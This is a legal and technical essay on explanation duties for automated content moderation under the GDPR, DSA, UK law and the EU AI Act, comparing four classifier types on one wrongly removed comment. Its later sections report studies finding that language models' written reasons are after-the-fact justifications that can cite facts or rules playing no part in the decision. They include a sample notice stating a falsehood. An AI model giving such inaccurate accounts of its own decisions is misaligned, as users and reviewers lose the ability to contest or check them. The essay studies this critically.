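The Board received 33 responses, 18 of them from companies and business associations. Some respondents objected to applying Article 22 to the automated removal of illegal content. Campaign groups generally wanted stricter data protection, and EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed the attention to error rates.

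The EDPB adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) on 17 September 2026. In its report on the consultation, it explains that the guidelines now recognise moderation as a matter of "substantial public interest". The guidelines also treat the DSA as providing the safeguards required by Article 22(2)(b) of the GDPR, the exception for decisions authorised by law.

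The draft already allowed exceptions, and the final version identifies one that platforms can use. A platform that relies on it does not need the user's consent and does not have to show that automated removal is necessary for its contract with the user. The reference to a substantial public interest may also help platforms with comments that reveal someone's religion or politics, because the GDPR uses the same phrase in its stricter conditions for such data.

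The scope of the exception is less clear. The change appears in the part of the guidelines about notices, which are reports of illegal content sent to a platform, and the Board's report refers to the DSA article on handling them. X's software found Mekić's post without a notice, and platforms base nearly all their removals on their own terms. The DSA regulates removals based on a platform's terms, but it does not obviously authorise them in the way that Article 22 requires.

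The safeguards are also weaker on sites exempt from the DSA's complaint rules. If a small forum lets software close accounts, its users may get only a statement of reasons, which is a weak replacement for human review. A court could disagree with the Board on either point, because the guidelines do not bind courts.

### What remains of the right to information

Even where the exception applies, the user can still ask how the decision was made. Article 15 grants information about the decisions that Article 22(1) describes, and a decision still fits that description when the law authorises it. The Court of Justice based the right to an explanation on the user's need to contest a decision under Article 22(3), which does not apply to decisions authorised by law, so a platform might argue that the user has no right to an explanation of them. Irion and colleagues, however, read the ability to contest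 a decision as a standard for how good the information has to be, not as a condition for receiving it. The DSA also gives users of most large platforms a right to complain, for which they need the same information.

| | Statement of reasons under the DSA | Explanation under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | most restrictions on a user's content or account | solely automated decisions with significant effects |
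| How the user gets it | the site sends it unasked | the user asks for it, though the site must give general information beforehand |
| Deadline | the day the restriction starts | normally one month |
| Main content | the rule and the facts relied on | the personal data used and how the software used them |

Academics have long disagreed about the first row for the GDPR (Metikoš, 2023). Articles 13 to 15 require information about the logic involved "at least" for decisions under Article 22, so they may sometimes require it for other automated decisions too. If so, the person who wrote comment B might be entitled to an explanation even though losing one comment is not a significant effect.

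That author, like anyone else, can also ask for a copy of the personal data that the site holds about them, whether or not it has made an automated decision. Irion and colleagues point out that, according to the Board's guidance on access, this includes the results of algorithms. If the site has stored the score of 0.93 with the comment, the author could request it, along with any label such as "hate speech" and the site's record of the removal. These would not explain how the classifier arrived at 0.93, but they would show whether software removed the comment and whether the site had recorded any other reason.

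### Proposed changes in the EU

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Article 22 currently gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with three exceptions. The new version would instead state that such decisions are allowed in those same three situations. It would also make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. A platform could then argue more easily that its contract with users allows software to moderate their posts. Users would keep their rights to human review and to contest the decision.

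Another part of the proposal, which could matter more to someone in Mekić's position, would let companies refuse or charge for access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. X told the court that Mekić was a journalist writing a doctorate on automated decisions, and that he might publish articles about its systems. The Court of Justice has held that, under current law, people do not have to give reasons for a request and may have purposes other than data protection, so the Amsterdam court found no abuse. The new wording would have given X a stronger argument, and it would do the same for other platforms that receive requests from researchers and reporters.

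The European Parliament and the member states' governments must adopt the proposal before it can take effect, and they can amend it. The Board's guidelines of September 2026 still apply the existing Article 22.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, lets companies make most significant decisions by software alone if they have a lawful reason to process the data. They must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

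The old restrictions remain for decisions based wholly or partly on sensitive data, such as religious beliefs or political opinions. They could cover more moderation than it first appears, because a classifier that processes the post "As a Muslim, I was called vermin on the bus today" processes information about the author's religion, even though the site uses it only to find abuse. Whether removing the post would be a decision "based" partly on that information depends on how the classifier used it, which the site may not know.

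The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". To judge whether human involvement was meaningful, a company must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. A moderator who always accepts the software's recommendation would probably not provide meaningful involvement under UK law either.

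### The EU's AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act expressly gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it can apply when a person made the final decision with the system's help, so it would suit cases where a moderator removes a comment after reading a classifier's score.

But the right covers only high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, such as those used in hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Content moderation is not on the list. One entry covers systems intended to influence how people vote, but a hate speech filter does not have that purpose, even if its mistakes affect an election campaign. Another covers systems that make decisions about work relationships. A video creator paid by a platform might argue that this entry covers a classifier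 that cuts off those payments. That would stretch the wording, since the entry is about managing workers and a moderation classifier classifies content.

The AI Act would also exclude the simplest filters for a different reason. *EU AI Act and GDPR* (Cooper, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) points out that automated processing can be as basic as a rule-based algorithm, while the AI Act covers only systems that can infer how to produce their output. A word list written entirely by people infers nothing. The GDPR does not require inference, so a user locked out of an account by a word list can invoke Article 22, as can one locked out by a language model.

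## Which classifiers can meet the legal requirements

Supporters of interpretable models often argue that the law requires them. *Transparent AI* (2025), for example, calls interpretability "a fundamental requirement" and cites the EU's AI Act. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) adds Article 22 of the GDPR. The AI Act's list of high-risk systems leaves out content moderation, so for a hate speech filter the argument has to rest on the DSA and the GDPR. It then has three premises:

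1. The law requires a site to give reasons when it removes a comment.
2. Those reasons must describe how the classifier reached its result.
3. Only an interpretable model can supply such a description.

The DSA requires platforms to give reasons for their moderation decisions but not to describe the classifier. The GDPR requires a description of the classifier for some decisions, and it is unsettled whether a black-box model can meet that requirement.

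### Reasons about the comment and reasons about the software

When a site removes a comment under its own terms, *Article 17* of the DSA requires a statement of reasons that names the term and explains "why the information is considered to be incompatible" with it, so the explanation is about the comment. The site must also give "information on the use of automated means". The article's only example of this is whether software detected the content, though someone could read the phrase as including how the software works. In line with the narrower reading, *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) describes a statement of reasons as a justification.

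Campaigners for better notices also want more information about the comment. In a complaint about Facebook, the German civil rights organisation GFF (2025) argues that a notice must state which aspect of the content is at issue, and it makes the same argument against YouTube. Ranucci and colleagues infer from Article 17 that each removal should be traceable to a clause of the site's rules. A site could meet both standards without replacing its classifier.

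The GDPR goes further when software alone makes a decision with significant effects, requiring the platform to describe the procedure it "actually applied". Irion and colleagues argue that a platform therefore can't just say that an account broke the rules without saying where, when and why, because that leaves the user nothing to dispute.

The two Amsterdam rulings on Danny Mekić's shadow ban show the difference between the GDPR and the DSA. In the GDPR case, the court ordered X to disclose the factors behind the automated decision. A day later, in the DSA case, a judge at the same court refused to order X to explain the restriction because X had already done so during the proceedings, according to DSA Observatory.

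### Can a black-box model supply the description?

The Dutch data protection authority has come close to saying that it cannot. In draft guidance on explaining automated decisions, published in April 2026, the authority sorts models into three groups (PPC Land, *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals*, 2026).

| Group | Examples | How to explain a decision |
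|---|---|---|
| Insightful | a few rules, small regression models, small decision trees | follow the steps from input to output |
| Partly explainable with extra work | many rules, regression models with many variables, large trees, some neural networks | use tools such as LIME, SHAP or counterfactuals, and add further information where needed |
| Opaque | systems whose inputs interact in complicated ways | no available technique seems sufficient |

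In an insightful model, raising an input always moves the result in the same direction. Neural text classifiers generally don't behave this way, as the effect of "called" in the LIME example showed, so a transformer would belong in the middle group at best. The authority also cites a study that found no available technique explains a decision completely enough for the affected person to check it. The authority tells organisations to work out whether they will be able to explain an opaque model's decisions before they deploy it.

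If courts adopted this view, a site could not let an opaque network close people's accounts without human involvement, unless a legal exception applied. But the guidance was only a draft by one national authority, which planned to publish a final version later in 2026, according to the CPDP conference listing *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*. *Going Beyond "Computer Says No"* (2026) notes that the Court of Justice left open what makes information about a decision "meaningful".

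The Dutch groups also don't separate interpretable models from black-box ones. A logistic regression with 195,000 word weights would fall into the same group as some neural networks. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts expect from explanations under the GDPR, warns that even a formally interpretable model can be too complex for ordinary users. For a single short comment, though, a site could list the few weights that affected the decision.

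*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) identifies the properties that an explanation needs under the AI Act, then ranks post-hoc methods by how well they provide them. This approach doesn't rule out any type of model in advance. The ranking doesn't transfer directly to moderation, because the GDPR's requirements differ from the AI Act's.

### Four explanations of the same mistake

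Suppose four sites have each wrongly removed comment B, "My neighbour was called vermin on the bus today". Each site uses a different classifier, and the author asks why the comment disappeared. The site with a dictionary could answer:

> We removed your comment because it contains "vermin", which has a weight of 3 on our word list. We remove comments whose weights total more than 2.

This explanation is true, complete and easy to follow. The commenter can reply that the comment reports an insult rather than making one, a difference the list cannot detect. To meet the DSA, the site might add that the comment broke its rule against dehumanising people. That part of the notice would be false, and the commenter could see where the mistake was.

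The site with a decision tree could write:

> We removed your comment because it contains the listed word "vermin" and you have had a comment removed before.

This is also true and clear, and it reveals something the author could not have guessed from the comment. The author can object that an old removal is irrelevant, or that it never happened. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that errors sometimes come from outside a model's logic. If the site had recorded someone else's removal under this author's name, the tree would have applied its checks correctly and still produced the wrong result.

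The site with a neural network could highlight "vermin" and write:

> Our software scored your comment 0.93 for hate speech, and we remove everything above 0.9. The highlighted word raised the score most. Without it, your comment would have scored 0.10.

The site can take the first score from its records and check the last score by running the classifier again without the highlighted word. The claim about that word is less certain, because another attribution method might highlight a different one. The notice also doesn't explain why "was called" didn't lower the score enough.

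Most authors could understand this notice, but it gives them limited help with an appeal. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes people who accept a decision and want to know what to change from people who think the decision is wrong. The notice helps the first group by showing how to write a comment that the software would accept, but comment B needed no rewriting. The score may be more useful for an appeal. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* argues that information about a model's uncertainty can support a challenge even though it is not an explanation. An author could point out that 0.93 is barely above the threshold and, if the site disclosed the figure, that a third of removals at that threshold are mistakes.

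The site with a language model could send the most readable answer:

> Your comment breaks rule 3, which forbids comparing people to animals. You described your neighbour as vermin.

Rule 3 exists, but the notice's second sentence is false because someone else used the word. The author can point out the error in one line, which makes the notice useful for an appeal. But the author can't tell from the notice whether rule 3 had anything to do with the flag.

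Whether a classifier can meet the legal requirements depends partly on when it writes its reasons. Majumdar and colleagues asked their models for an explanation and exact quotations from Bluesky's policy in a separate message, after each model had chosen a label. They also asked for quotations when the model had allowed the post. Text written after a decision cannot have influenced it, so a site that collects reasons this way gets an after-the-fact justification, even if the quotations are precise.

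Chance and Chang found other signs that written reasons can be a poor guide to how a model decides. Different models gave similar reasons even when they labeled reclaimed slurs differently. When the researchers added definitions to the prompt, the models repeated words from them in their reasons for both labels. Chance and Chang conclude that the definitions changed how models justified their decisions more than how they made them. The repeated words are weak evidence for this, since a model that applied a definition properly would also mention it when explaining why a post did not fit. The drop in some models' accuracy after the definitions were added is stronger evidence.

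The Dutch authority's draft does not accept a language model's account of itself as an explanation under the GDPR. In its example, a model asked for the square root of 9 answers "3" and adds that 3 multiplied by itself is 9, which explains the answer but not the system. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) takes a similar view of the reasons chatbots give for refusing requests, treating them as language that developers have trained the models to use.

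A site could give a more accurate account by describing the procedure: "We gave a language model your comment and our rules, and it answered that the comment breaks rule 3." This identifies the data and the main step but doesn't explain how the model got from the comment to the answer, so a court might find it not detailed enough.

Another option is to combine methods, as *Explain the Flag* does by pairing language models with human-compiled vocabularies in English, French and Greek. Human evaluators preferred the combination to language models alone. Users can check a vocabulary match, but the language model's part of the explanation remains uncertain.

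According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), detailed disclosure can help people avoid detection, so the Dutch draft lets organisations limit an explanation if they can show a concrete risk, but not withhold it entirely.

### The four systems against five requirements

The first three requirements in the table concern the DSA notice, and the fourth concerns the site's yearly report. The last comes from the GDPR and applies only if software alone made a decision with significant effects.

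| Requirement | Dictionary | Decision tree | Neural network with highlighted words | Language model citing a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground for removal | site must link each word to a rule | site must link each path to a rule | site must link each label to a rule | model can draft it, but may misread the comment |
| Facts relied on | exact | exact, including the earlier removal | score is exact, highlights are estimates | may include facts that played no part |
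| Disclosure of automation | site's own records | site's own records | site's own records | site's own records |
| Error rates | tests on labelled comments | tests on labelled comments | tests on labelled comments | tests on labelled comments |
| Procedure actually applied | yes | yes, if the tree is small | doubtful | doubtful, and a model's account of itself is probably not enough |

An interpretable model gives a site no advantage in disclosing automation or measuring errors. A language model may explain the ground for removal better than a dictionary, because it can relate the particular comment to the wording of the rule. A site could also use a dictionary to flag comments and a language model to draft the notices, but someone would have to check that the drafts matched the actual reason for each flag.

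If a moderator makes the decision, the facts relied on are those the moderator considered, but Article 17 of the DSA does not make clear what they are when software decides alone. They are arguably the facts the software used, which a site with a neural network can only estimate. On that reading, the DSA would require a small part of what the GDPR requires.

### Justifications and causal accounts

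A justification explains why a comment breaks a rule, while a causal account explains why the system flagged it. Either can be right when the other is wrong. The causal account of why the dictionary flagged comment B is completely accurate, but there is no good justification for removing it. A network might flag comment A, "These people are vermin", only because it appeared under an article about refugees. Removing it would be justified, but the network would probably remove harmless comments under the same article too.

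*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) examined public submissions about challenging algorithmic decisions and found little discussion of what an explanation should contain to support a challenge. It also raises the question of whether an explanation that helps someone decide whether to appeal is enough for the appeal itself. For most single comments, the appeal depends on the justification for the removal. A reviewer can read comment B, compare it with rule 3 and restore it without knowing anything about the classifier.

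A causal explanation matters more when the site could not defend the real cause. In a case described in the Dutch draft, a computer rejected a Finnish man's loan application. When he asked why, he learned that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. A letter saying that he did not meet the lender's criteria would have hidden this. Similarly, a classifier might remove a comment because of its dialect, and a notice citing rule 3 would give the author no reason to suspect it.

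An explanation can score well on a quality test even if the decision it supports is wrong. *HateXScore* (2026), whose introduction cites the DSA's transparency requirements, rates explanations of hate speech labels on six datasets in English, Chinese and Korean. In one example, the explanation is well justified, but the label it supports differs from the dataset's. The researchers suggest that such cases can reveal mistakes in the dataset. On a moderated site, the same result could also mean that the model had convincingly explained a wrongful removal.

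### Human reasons and repeated mistakes

A site could object that human moderators also justify their decisions without explaining what caused them. A tired moderator who skims comment B and reacts to the word "vermin" will report only that it breaks rule 3. The DSA allows this from a person, so demanding a causal account from software that makes the same decision might seem unfair.

The usual reply is that software repeats its mistakes. A model that erred as often as MiniMax M3.1 Flash did on the HateCheck texts that quote hate speech to condemn it would wrongly flag about 3,100 of 20,000 such comments. A careless moderator affects only the comments in one queue, and a colleague might decide differently. Moderators can also repeat a mistake if they all follow the same bad instruction, but their employer can read that instruction and change it.

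The reply is right about the danger, but it supports audits more than longer notices. If 3,100 people each learned that "vermin" had raised their score, none of them would see the pattern, but an auditor who measured the error rate on quoted abuse would. Chance and Chang found that the treatment of reclaimed slurs depended less on a stated policy than on which company's system a platform used, which a notice about one post would not reveal either.

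Once someone has found a mistake, an interpretable model makes it easier to find others with the same cause. A site that restores comment B can search its dictionary's log for every other comment removed for "vermin" alone, and have people check them. With a neural network, the site can search for similar comments, but it cannot be sure which ones the network flagged for the same reason.

### When a moderator makes the final decision

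A site that cannot explain its model could have a moderator decide instead. If the moderator really decides, the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions do not apply, and the site may only have to give the user a justification, which the moderator can write.

For human intervention to be meaningful, the Dutch authority's guidance of July 2025 requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. For comment B, a reviewer might need to read the conversation around it. Reviewers may also need to understand the software. In *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), the authority's summary of an earlier consultation, respondents warned that some algorithms are almost impossible to follow and therefore not transparent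 enough for the people who review their results.

Explanations often make people follow a model's advice even when it is wrong, so showing moderators a more persuasive explanation weakens the site's claim that a person made the decision. If moderators accept nearly all of the model's advice, a court could treat the decision as solely automated, and the site would again have to describe the procedure, which it had hoped to avoid.

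The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decision-making and for giving people too little information about profiling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case did not concern content moderation, but Article 22 applies to platforms too.

Moderators who nearly always agree with the software may still be reviewing its decisions carefully. If the software is right about 98 of every 100 comments it flags, careful moderators will confirm about 98. But if a third of the flagged comments break no rule, as in the example with a threshold of 0.9, moderators who confirm 98 of every 100 have missed at least 31 of about 33 mistakes. A site can tell these cases apart by adding comments with known answers to the queue and counting how many wrong flags moderators reject.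 It could also ask moderators for their own decision before showing them the model's reasons.
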